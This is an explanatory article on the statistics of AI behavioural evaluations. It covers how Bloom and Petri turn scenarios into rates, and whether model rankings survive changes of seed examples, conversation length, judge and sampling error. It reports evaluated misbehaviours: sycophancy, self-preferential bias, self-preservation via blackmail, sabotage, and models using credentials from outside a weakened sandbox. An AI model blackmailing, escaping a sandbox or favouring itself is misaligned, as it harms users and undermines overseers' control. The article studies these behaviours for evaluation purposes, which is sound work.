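# Do model rankings in behavioural evaluations survive a change of few-shot examples, conversation length or judge?

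## How a behavioural evaluation produces a ranking

A behavioural evaluation tests how often, or how strongly, an AI model shows a given behaviour, such as flattering the user, resisting shutdown, or picking its own work as the best when asked to judge impartially. Capability evaluations instead measure what a model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. That model has the capability but lacks the propensity, the usual term for a systematic tendency to behave in some way.

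Developers and outside testers often run one behavioural evaluation on many models and publish the results side by side. Readers mostly take away a ranking, such as which models flatter users least and most. To produce that ranking, the evaluators have to decide what scenarios to write, how long the conversations run, which model plays the user and which model scores the result. Another team could make different, equally reasonable decisions and might get a different ranking.

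### Why there is no answer key

An evaluation of flattery has no answer key like the one a marker uses to grade a mathematics benchmark, partly because people disagree about individual cases. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced a tool that probes models for many kinds of misbehaviour at once, says that what counts as misaligned behaviour is inherently subjective and that reasonable people can be expected to differ over it.

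Even agreement on every case would leave the rate of a behaviour unknown. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, their report on an Anthropic tool that measures one chosen behaviour at a time, point out that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in the model under test. There may not even be a single rate. A model may flatter novelists and not accountants, so any rate of flattery depends on the mix of situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object for this reason to the usual practice of reporting one aggregate rate over a set of prompts. They add that such a rate can confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. They propose marking each test item with the range of a trait, such as risk aversion, that leads to success on it, and then estimating the level of the trait that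 best explains a model's successes and failures. They tried this on four traits, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies material for more.

Gupta and colleagues had no answer key, so they checked their tool, Bloom, against models whose behaviour they had fixed in advance. They instructed a model to show one of ten quirks, hid the instructions from the models that ran and scored the conversations, and compared the quirky version with the ordinary one over 50 conversations each. Bloom separated the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is decent evidence that Bloom detects large differences. For the quirk of defending the dignity of inanimate objects, for example, Anthropic's announcement of Bloom shows the ordinary model near 0% and the quirky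 one around 70%. Two frontier models often score only a few points apart, and a tool can pass the quirk test without being able to rank them.

### From a seed file to a rate

Bloom starts from a seed configuration, a file in which the researcher describes the behaviour in words, adds any sample transcripts, names the model for each job and sets options such as conversation length. The behaviour might be self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when its task is to judge neutrally. Bloom turns this file into a number in four stages.

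In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and the sample transcripts. It writes an account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters, and summarises the transcripts. The later stages reuse this account.

In the ideation stage, a model writes the scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the system prompt (the standing instructions the tested model receives before the conversation) and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A scenario for self-preferential bias might present several equally good abstracts for a research paper, with a note that the tested model wrote one of them.

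The rollout stage turns scenarios into conversations with the model being tested, called the target model. A model plays the user and invents the output of any tools the target model calls. The conversation ends when it reaches its maximum number of turns or the behaviour has appeared. One complete conversation is called a rollout.

In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each finished transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. Another model then writes a report on the whole set. Here, "evaluator" means any model that writes, plays or judges, as opposed to the target.

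The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues also allow for the average score, which can produce a different ranking. Suppose the judge gives model X five scores of 7 and five of 1, and gives model Y ten scores of 6. X ranks higher by elicitation rate (50% against 0%), but Y ranks higher by average score (6 against 4). The ranking also depends on the threshold. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which takes its multi-turn conversations from Bloom, splits the same ten-point scale between 5 and 6. With that threshold, Y's rate rises to 100% and X's stays at 50%, so their ranking reverses even though the conversations and scores are the same.

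Anthropic published Bloom results for 16 frontier models on four behaviours. For each model and behaviour, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 rollouts, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage. Each ranking covers one behaviour, and the order of the models depends heavily on which behaviour it is. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 2% for delusional sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, but rates of 42% to 74% for the other three behaviours.

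Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with the third version of Petri and passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a new implementation in which a model writes a new scoring rubric for each behaviour, with descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A threshold of 7 would split the 5–7 band, which is another reason to report the threshold along with the rate.

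### What the researcher has to choose

The researcher chooses the wording of the behaviour description and how many of the scenarios are distinct. Bloom sets the number of distinct scenarios with a diversity parameter. At 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten base scenarios and four altered copies of each. The researcher also picks a model for ideation, for rollout and for judgment, and sets how much these models reason before they answer, with a separate setting for the target model. Other settings are how many turns a conversation may take, whether there is a simulated user, whether the target has tools, and whether the evaluator knows which model it is testing. Petri Bloom also lets the researcher change the target's temperature (how random its choice of words is), add fixed text to the start of its system prompt, and give the judge extra scoring instructions.

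Here, a setting is one fixed combination of such choices under which all the models are compared. The published benchmarks used quite different settings for different behaviours. For delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues ran five-turn conversations, supplied two sample transcripts and allowed the target no reasoning. For self-preservation, they ran five turns in a simulated environment with no user, supplied one transcript in which a model resorts to blackmail, and allowed a little reasoning. For self-preferential bias, they ran a single turn. A researcher can defend each of these choices, but to find out whether a ranking reflects the models themselves, they have to see what happens when one choice changes and the others stay fixed.

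The phrase "few-shot examples" needs some care, because it can refer to three different inputs.

A seed example is a sample transcript that shows the evaluator what sort of scenario to write. The target model never sees it. Changing the seed examples changes the questions. The "few-shot" examples in the quirk experiment were seed examples. So were those used by Gupta and colleagues, who found that their ranking of four Claude models was fairly stable when they varied the number of examples. Meridian Labs recommends two to five transcripts that show different facets of the behaviour.

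A prompt example is a solved case in the target model's own prompt, which is the older and more common meaning of "few-shot". *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) separates these examples from the task instruction and from the question itself. Changing the examples can change the model's answer even when the question stays the same.

A judge example sits in the prompt of the model that does the scoring. The conversation is already over by then, so the example can change only the score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a similar method, with rubrics that run from −3 to +3 and include sample annotations at each level to show the annotating model how neighbouring levels differ. Their annotator rates test questions, whereas Bloom's judge rates conversations, but the mechanism is the same.

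So evidence that a ranking survives a change of seed examples is no evidence that it survives a change of prompt examples. Changing the seed examples can also alter the marking as well as the questions, because Bloom passes its summaries of them to later stages, and Petri Bloom generates the judge's rubric from the same material.

### Scores can move without the order, and the order without the average

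A ranking lists models in order of score. A rank reversal happens when a change of setting makes two models swap places. The invented figures below show the elicitation rates of four models under three settings, with ranks in brackets (1 is the highest rate).

| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (1) | 28% (1) | 40% (2) |
| B | 40% (2) | 20% (2) | 50% (1) |
| C | 30% (3) | 12% (3) | 20% (4) |
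| D | 20% (4) | 4% (4) | 30% (3) |
| Average | 35% | 16% | 35% |

Between settings 1 and 2, every model's rate falls and the average drops by more than half, but the ranking stays the same. If setting 2 had longer conversations, one would conclude that length greatly reduces how much of the behaviour appears without affecting which model shows the most. Between settings 1 and 3, the average stays at 35%, so anyone who tracked only the average would miss that A and B have swapped places, as have C and D.

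Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 language models on 39 tasks, using many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that both the scores and the order of the models changed with the wording. One model, T0pp, came first on a task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. This shows that a seemingly harmless change can alter a ranking, but the study used capability tasks and models that are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to behavioural evaluations of current systems.

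The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. With n models and no ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four models make six pairs. Settings 1 and 3 agree on four of them (A and B each against C and D) and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Settings 1 and 2 agree on all six, so τ = 1. When models tie, Mizrahi and colleagues use a variant with the denominator √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where T and U count the ties in each ranking.

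For three or more rankings the usual measure is Kendall's W. Let m be the number of settings, add up each model's ranks over all the settings, and let S be the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In the table, the rank totals are 4 for A, 5 for B, 10 for C and 11 for D, and their mean is 7.5. The totals differ from the mean by −3.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the squares of these differences add up to S = 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37. With m = 3 and n = 4, W = (12 × 37)/(9 × 60) = 0.82. When settings agree, some models get low ranks in every setting and others get high ranks, so the totals are further apart than when settings disagree and the high and low ranks offset each other.

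W runs from 0 to 1, but independent random rankings give a W of about 1/m on average, where m is the number of rankings compared (*Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, 2026). Chance alone therefore yields about 0.33 with three settings and 0.5 with two, so a middling value may reflect little agreement beyond chance. With two settings, W reaches 0 only if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which uses W to compare rankings across evaluation settings, describes 0 as meaning the rankings are essentially random, which is a common but inaccurate description.

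*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that compares eleven models, avoids this problem by converting W to (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of settings. Spearman's correlation is another measure of agreement between two rankings, and it averages 0 under chance whatever the number of settings. For the invented table, the average correlation is 0.73. *GYROval* also corrects W for ties, which matters for behavioural evaluations because well-behaved models tend to cluster at zero. In Anthropic's chart, several Claude models have rates at or near 0% for both delusional sycophancy and sabotage, so their order on those measures means very little.

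### How much of an order is chance

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. For W, that means each setting orders the models at random. If the order in setting 1 is held fixed, each of the other two settings can put the four models in 24 orders, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 equally likely combinations. Of these, 19 give a W of 0.82 or more, so the p-value is 19/576, or 0.033.

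Many papers instead use a shortcut that compares m(n − 1)W with the chi-squared distribution, which here gives a p-value of about 0.06. By the convention that treats anything below 0.05 as significant, the table's agreement is significant by counting, which gives 0.033, but not by the shortcut. *GYROval* relies mainly on reshuffled rankings when it has only two settings to compare, because the standard test then has little power to detect agreement. A small p-value indicates only that the settings agree more than random orders would. The invented table's result is significant by counting even though two of its six pairs are reversed in setting 3.

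None of these measures accounts for sampling error in the rates. If a rate comes from 100 rollouts, another 100 would give a somewhat different one. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited sampling would give. For a rate p from n independent rollouts it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so model A's 50% under setting 1, from 100 rollouts, has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the measured rate, which for model A is from 40% to 60%. Model B's interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Running setting 1 again could well reverse the order of A and B, even though the setting had not changed.

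Bloom adds a source of variation that a fixed list of questions doesn't have. Each run produces new scenarios, and the model that plays the user adapts to what the target says, so two target models normally face different conversations. For single-turn tests, Bloom can hold the wording fixed. Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little when a scenario nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour, and varied a lot when it sometimes did. Models that show the behaviour at middling rates are therefore likely to be the hardest to rank.

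Published error bars need checking for the same reason. Petri's charts show 95% confidence intervals, while Bloom's show the standard deviation across three suites, which describes how much the suites differ from one another. Dividing that standard deviation by √3 gives the standard error of the three-suite average, but a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is only a rough estimate.

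On self-preservation, Anthropic's chart puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 10%, so Gemini ranks ahead by three points. If the 300 rollouts behind each figure were independent, the standard errors would be about 1.5 and 1.7 points.

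## When a small difference between two models is more than chance

Whether that three-point gap means anything depends on the standard error of the gap, which is larger than the standard error of either rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models tested separately:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The standard error of the gap is 2.3 points here, so the 3-point gap is 1.3 standard errors. Statisticians call this ratio z, and a difference is significant at the 5% level when z lies outside ±1.96. A z of 1.3 has a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with either model scoring higher.

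### What the bars on Bloom's chart measure

Readers can't get this result from the error bars in Gupta and colleagues' chart, because the bars show the standard deviation across three suites, not a standard error or a confidence interval.

If a hypothetical model's three suites give rates of 16%, 20% and 24%, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the plotted bar runs from 16% to 24%. The bar shows how far a single suite tends to land from the average. The headline figure is the average of all three suites, which varies less and has a standard error of 4/√3 = 2.3 points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three numbers, a 95% confidence interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96, and runs from about 10% to 30%. The plotted bar is therefore wider than one standard error but much narrower than a 95%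 interval. If suite results are normally distributed, a bar of this type contains the true rate about 77% of the time.

Three repeats also give a poor estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured one, so a measured 4 points is compatible with anything from 2 to 25. A short error bar may be due to chance, so it is poor evidence that one model behaves more consistently than another. Five repeats would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured value, which is still wide.

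The 300 rollouts contain more information than the three suite averages. If they are independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/300), again 2.3 points, but now the ordinary multiplier applies and the interval is 15.5% to 24.5%. However, the scenarios in a suite come from one ideation run and may share themes. If they do, the rollouts are not independent and the true standard error is larger.

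We can check this with the published data by dividing each model's measured variance across suites by the variance that independent rollouts would produce, then averaging this ratio over the 16 models. One model's three suites supply two independent pieces of information about the spread, and 16 models supply 32, which narrows the range from 0.5–6.3 to about 0.8–1.3. An average ratio near 1 would support the simple formula. It makes sense to do this separately for each behaviour, because the self-preservation suite varied the most when Gupta and colleagues ran suites for three behaviours five times each. They attributed this to longer conversations and to GPT-5's inconsistency as a judge.

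### Testing one difference

Miller's formulas rest on a particular picture of an evaluation. The questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions, and the quantity of interest is the average score over that population. He splits the score on question i into two parts:

s(i) = x(i) + ε(i)

Here x(i) is the average score the model would get if it answered question i infinitely many times, and ε(i) is the random difference between the score of one answer and that average. The standard error of the average score over n independent questions is √(Var(s)/n). When every score is 0 or 1, this becomes the √(p(1 − p)/n) used above.

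In a behavioural evaluation, each question is a scenario, and the score is 1 if the judge's mark reaches the threshold. Treating the questions as a sample from a larger population suits Bloom better than most benchmarks, because a model generates new scenarios on demand. That population is the set of scenarios that the chosen seed file and ideation model would produce. A significant difference between two models applies to that population, and changing the seed file changes the population. The standard error covers chance variation within one setting but not the effect of changing the setting.

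Suppose model X shows a behaviour in 20% of 300 rollouts and model Y shows it in 26% of 300. Their standard errors are 2.3 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points and z = 6/3.4 = 1.75. The p-value is 0.08, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

One should then ask whether the test had much hope of finding a six-point gap. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Miller's formula for the number of questions is:

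n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to be detected. The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. K is the number of times each model answers each question, and σ² is the average variance due to chance in a single answer. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' x values. With separate scenarios for each model and one rollout per scenario, the bracket reduces to p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B)).

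For 20% against 26%, that gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.192)/0.06², or about 770 rollouts per model. For 20% against 22% it gives about 6,500, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. With only 300 rollouts per model, the power to detect a true six-point gap is about 42%. Only measured gaps of about 6.7 points or more are significant at this sample size, so any significant result would overstate the true gap. Starting from a rate of 20%, 300 rollouts per model are enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points.

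### What pairing saves

All of this assumes that each model faces its own scenarios. If both face the same ones, part of the noise cancels out. Some scenarios tempt nearly every model and some tempt almost none, and a model that happens to get a tempting batch looks worse than it is. When both models get the same batch, it affects both. Miller's paired standard error is

SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r)

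where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across scenarios.

Suppose X and Y, from the earlier example, share 300 scenarios. Both show the behaviour in 42, only X in 18, only Y in 36, and neither in 204. The rates are still 20% and 26%. The correlation between the models' results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points, and z rises to 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.014. The difference is now significant, although the rates and the number of rollouts haven't changed. The comparison depends on the 54 scenarios in which the models disagreed, which split 36 to 18.

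Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports that frontier models' question scores on popular evaluations have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. In this example, z rises from 2.1 to 3.2 as the correlation increases across that range. But those evaluations mostly test capability, and models tend to find the same maths problems hard. They may not tend to flatter the same users, so it would be better to measure the correlation for each behaviour before relying on it. The table shows the rollouts per model needed for 80% power.

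| True rates | Separate scenarios | Same scenarios, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 150 |
| 20% and 26% | 770 | 390 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 600 |

Pairing can also change the conclusion drawn from several benchmarks. In Miller's invented example, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than it loses the third. After he pairs the models' scores on each question and accounts for related questions, only Galleon's win is statistically significant.

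Regenerating the scenarios for each model loses this advantage. Scenario 17 for X and scenario 17 for Y are then unrelated, so their scores are uncorrelated and r is zero. The separate-scenarios column applies to Bloom's chart, where each model had its own suites. The evaluator can recover much of the advantage by generating scenarios once and running every target model on them. The simulated user will still adapt to each target's replies, which adds random variation to each score and lowers r, but the situation stays the same. Self-preferential bias is harder to test with shared scenarios, because each scenario has to present one option as the target's own work. The evaluator could still keep the options fixed and change only the name attached to one of them.

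Running each scenario several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise. Miller works through a case in which scores are 0 or 1 and question difficulty is spread evenly. Two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Repeats help when scenarios are scarce, but when the number of rollouts is the limit, an extra rollout is more useful on a new scenario than on an old one. With B rollouts in total and K per scenario, the variance of a model's average is (K × Var(x) + σ²)/B, which grows with K.

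Miller warns against lowering the target model's temperature to get steadier scores. That changes the behaviour under study and may not reduce the noise. In his true/false example, setting the temperature to zero makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the variance between questions.

### Why 50 related scenarios are worth fewer than 50

A Bloom suite of 50 scenarios can consist of ten base scenarios with five variants each. The variants may not be separate evidence, although every scenario has been counted that way so far. A model that flatters an anxious novelist will probably flatter the same novelist when the novel is about something else. When Gupta and colleagues ran such a suite, variants of one scenario were much like repeats of it, and only the scenarios with middling scores varied much.

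Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for scenarios that belong together:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different scenarios within the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. If related scenarios tend to score alike, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and raised it by about 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

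For planning, survey statisticians use a shortcut, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of scenarios per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the number of independent rollouts that would be equally informative. With ten base scenarios, five variants each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 rollouts are as informative as about 17 independent ones.

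The right value of ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two capability benchmarks. In the first, a small mathematics model answered school mathematics problems built from templates. The templates explained about three quarters of the variance, and at that level the 50 rollouts would be worth about 13. The second was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The repositories explained only 3% to 4% of the variance, and at that level the 50 rollouts would be worth about 44. Variants of a single base scenario look much more like problems from one template than like tasks from one repository.

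Qiu also showed that the usual formula can greatly understate uncertainty when problems share templates. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much the model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

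Clustered methods are also less reliable when there are few clusters. With ten templates, resampling whole templates, which is closely related to Miller's adjustment, gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu got much closer to the intended 95% by estimating ρ on separate pilot data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Qiu's method seems better for a suite with ten base scenarios, and earlier runs of the same evaluation could serve as the pilot.

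Bloom's chart used 100 distinct rollouts per suite, so variants aren't a problem there. But each suite is a cluster, and in large clusters even a small correlation can greatly increase the standard error. If scenarios from the same ideation run had a ρ of 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, and 300 rollouts would give only as much information as 150 independent ones. The standard error for a rate of 20% would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 points. Three suites of one model are too few to reveal a correlation that small, which is a good reason to pool the spread across all 16 models.

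### Sixteen models make 120 pairs

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison, and 16 models make 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. If all the models had the same true rate of a behaviour, about six pairs would still differ significantly by chance, or about 24 over four behaviours. The observed rates would also appear to rank the models. With a true rate of 20% and 300 independent rollouts per model, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about eight points on average.

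A comparison between two models needs no correction if the pair was chosen in advance. But someone who picks two models because they look far apart on the chart, and then tests them, has in effect made all 120 comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Each pair then has to reach a p-value of 0.0004, or a z of about 3.5, which for rates between 20% and 26% means a gap of about 12 points.

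In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers the Bonferroni correction too strict when models share test items, because the comparisons then overlap heavily. Based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, he recommends Šidák's procedure, which is slightly less strict, for confidence intervals that have to hold for all pairs at once. For p-values he recommends step-down methods, which test the strongest difference against the strictest threshold and relax the threshold for each subsequent difference. One of these, the Romano–Wolf procedure, resamples the data to account for the overlap, and he recommends it only for evaluations with at least 30 items. His software, evalstats, also sorts models into groups it can't statistically distinguish.

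Grouping models into bands is often fairer than listing them in numbered order. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranks 39 models on summarisation and question answering. On the full evaluation, only about seven of the 38 neighbouring pairs (18%) were distinguishable for summarisation, and about two (5%) for question answering. The benchmark gives every dataset equal weight, including internal ones with as few as 40 items. The public datasets alone separated more neighbours, 26% for summarisation and 24% for question answering.

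A ranking can still be useful when the gaps between neighbouring models aren't significant. If three models show a behaviour in 20%, 26% and 32% of 300 rollouts each, neither neighbouring gap is significant (z = 1.75 and 1.6), but the gap between the first and third is (z = 3.4). The data leave little doubt that the first model shows less of the behaviour than the third, though they don't establish which model is second.

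### Small samples and rates near zero

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for it. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with a known true success rate, and counted how often each type of interval contained that rate. The usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

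The interval fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model never shows the behaviour in the sampled conversations, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that a finite number of conversations can prove the behaviour never occurs. This matters for behavioural evaluations because several models often score at or near 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single rate. The Wilson interval is

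(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 0 cases in 300 rollouts it runs from 0% to 1.3%, and for 3 in 300 from 0.3% to 2.9%, where the usual formula gives −0.1% to 2.1%. The other option is Bayesian. Start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k cases in n rollouts, the probability of each possible rate follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the middle 95% of it is the interval.

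*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of how models lose sight of a user's goal when they give advice, uses Wilson intervals for its smaller cells. DeepSeek-V3 showed this behaviour in 8 of 35 responses to one family of prompts, a rate of 22.9% with an interval from 12.1% to 39.0%. The paper treats a model as distinguishable from the frontier models when the bottom of its interval is above their measured rate. This is slightly too generous because it ignores the sampling error in the frontier rate, whereas a test of the difference would include the error in both rates.

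To compare two models tested on separate scenarios, Bowyer and colleagues draw many values from each model's Beta distribution and look at the differences. This also gives the probability that one model's true rate is higher, which ordinary significance tests can't provide. In the earlier example of 20% and 26% (60 and 78 cases in 300), that probability is about 96%. This is compatible with the difference not being significant, because a two-sided p-value of 0.08 corresponds to about 4% in one direction. The 96% also depends on the starting assumption that the two rates are unrelated and could lie anywhere. Assuming instead that successive versions of a model tend to behave alike would give a lower probability.

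The advice is less settled for paired data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' scores. In Arawjo's simulations, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items. For small samples, both papers advise against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed scores many times and tend to be too narrow.

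The choice of interval formula makes little difference for a middling rate from 300 independent rollouts. For a rate of 20%, the Wilson interval is 15.9% to 24.9%, and the usual formula gives 15.5% to 24.5%. The choice matters for suites of 50, and for any model with a rate near 0% or 100%.

### Significant, large and equal

A statistically significant difference can be small. With 100,000 rollouts per model, a difference between 20% and 20.5% would be significant, but hardly anybody would choose a model on that basis. With today's sample sizes, the more common mistake is to conclude that two models are equal because the difference between them isn't significant, when the test was too small to show whether they differ.

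Results from November 2026 include a near-tie and several clear gaps. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that models had to escape to complete most of the tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

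If the 1,800 scenarios per model are independent, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 is about 17 standard errors, and no reasonable correction would remove it. The two-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 has a z of 3.0, which is significant on its own. If the scenarios came in groups of related variants with a design effect of 4, z would fall to 1.5, below the usual threshold for significance, although a paired comparison would raise it again if all models faced the same scenarios. The 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has a z of 0.3.

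To claim that the last two models are equal, one needs an equivalence margin, the largest gap that counts as no difference. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests to try to reject a gap larger than the margin, one in each direction. If both reject at 5%, the models are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. For Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.2 points. The two are therefore equivalent within two points, but the data can't establish that they are equivalent within one.

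The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it's easy to pick one that the interval just satisfies. The margin should depend on how the ranking will be used. A company choosing between two customer-service models might ignore a two-point difference in flattery but care about a much smaller difference in sabotage.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes many rollouts. If both have a true rate of 20%, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within two points requires about 6,900 separate rollouts per model. In the example of 20% against 26%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 11.6 points, so with a five-point margin the models are neither significantly different by the usual two-sided test nor equivalent. A ranking ought to include a way to mark such pairs. It could order two models when they differ significantly, list them as tied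 when they are equivalent within a stated margin, and mark them as undecided otherwise.

### Error bars in system cards

Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents in which it reports its tests of new models, mention uncertainty in their summaries of behavioural results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". The same sentence describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts, without that qualification. The card for Mythos 5.1 reports slightly lower net accuracy on factual questions than Mythos 5 and adds "(within error bars)".

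How much such a phrase conveys depends on what the error bars show, and developers follow different conventions. Arawjo finds in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, that most bars on developers' charts extend one standard error each way, often without a label. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, was the only organisation he came across that plotted labelled 95% intervals, though Petri's charts do so too. His examples are capability results, but readers of behavioural charts face the same difficulty. The table shows what it means when two models' bars just touch, assuming bars of equal length and independent measurements.

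| What the bar extends to on each side | p-value when two bars just touch |
|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 |
| A 95% confidence interval | 0.006 |
| One standard deviation across three suites, as on Bloom's chart | 0.07 |

When error bars show one standard error, two models' bars can be clearly apart even though the difference isn't significant. Bars that show 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. "Within error bars" can therefore describe quite different amounts of evidence. Reporting an interval for the difference between the two models avoids this problem.

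Arawjo also quotes a label from Anthropic's recent benchmark charts, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that readers can't tell from it whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the label is literal, the bars would also be too short for any claim about problems outside the test. Resampling a model's answers within each problem captures the chance variation in individual answers, Miller's ε, but not the chance variation in which problems are in the test.

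Anthropic's broadest behavioural test is its automated audit, in which one model probes the target and another scores the transcripts. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and is scored on roughly 30 dimensions. With about two sessions per scenario, the design effect is at most 2, so the sessions are equivalent to between 1,150 and 2,300 independent ones. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Comparing one model with three others on 30 dimensions makes 90 comparisons, of which four or five would appear significant by chance if the models were all alike. If every model faces the same handwritten scenarios, Anthropic can publish paired differences with their intervals,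 and readers wouldn't have to judge the order from separate bars, as they do with Bloom's chart.

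## Four Claude models ranked under thirteen settings

In a case study of self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues directly tested whether a ranking survives a change of setting, which is a separate question from how much it varies by chance. They ranked four Claude models (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) under thirteen settings: five numbers of seed examples, four limits on the number of turns, and four levels of evaluator reasoning.

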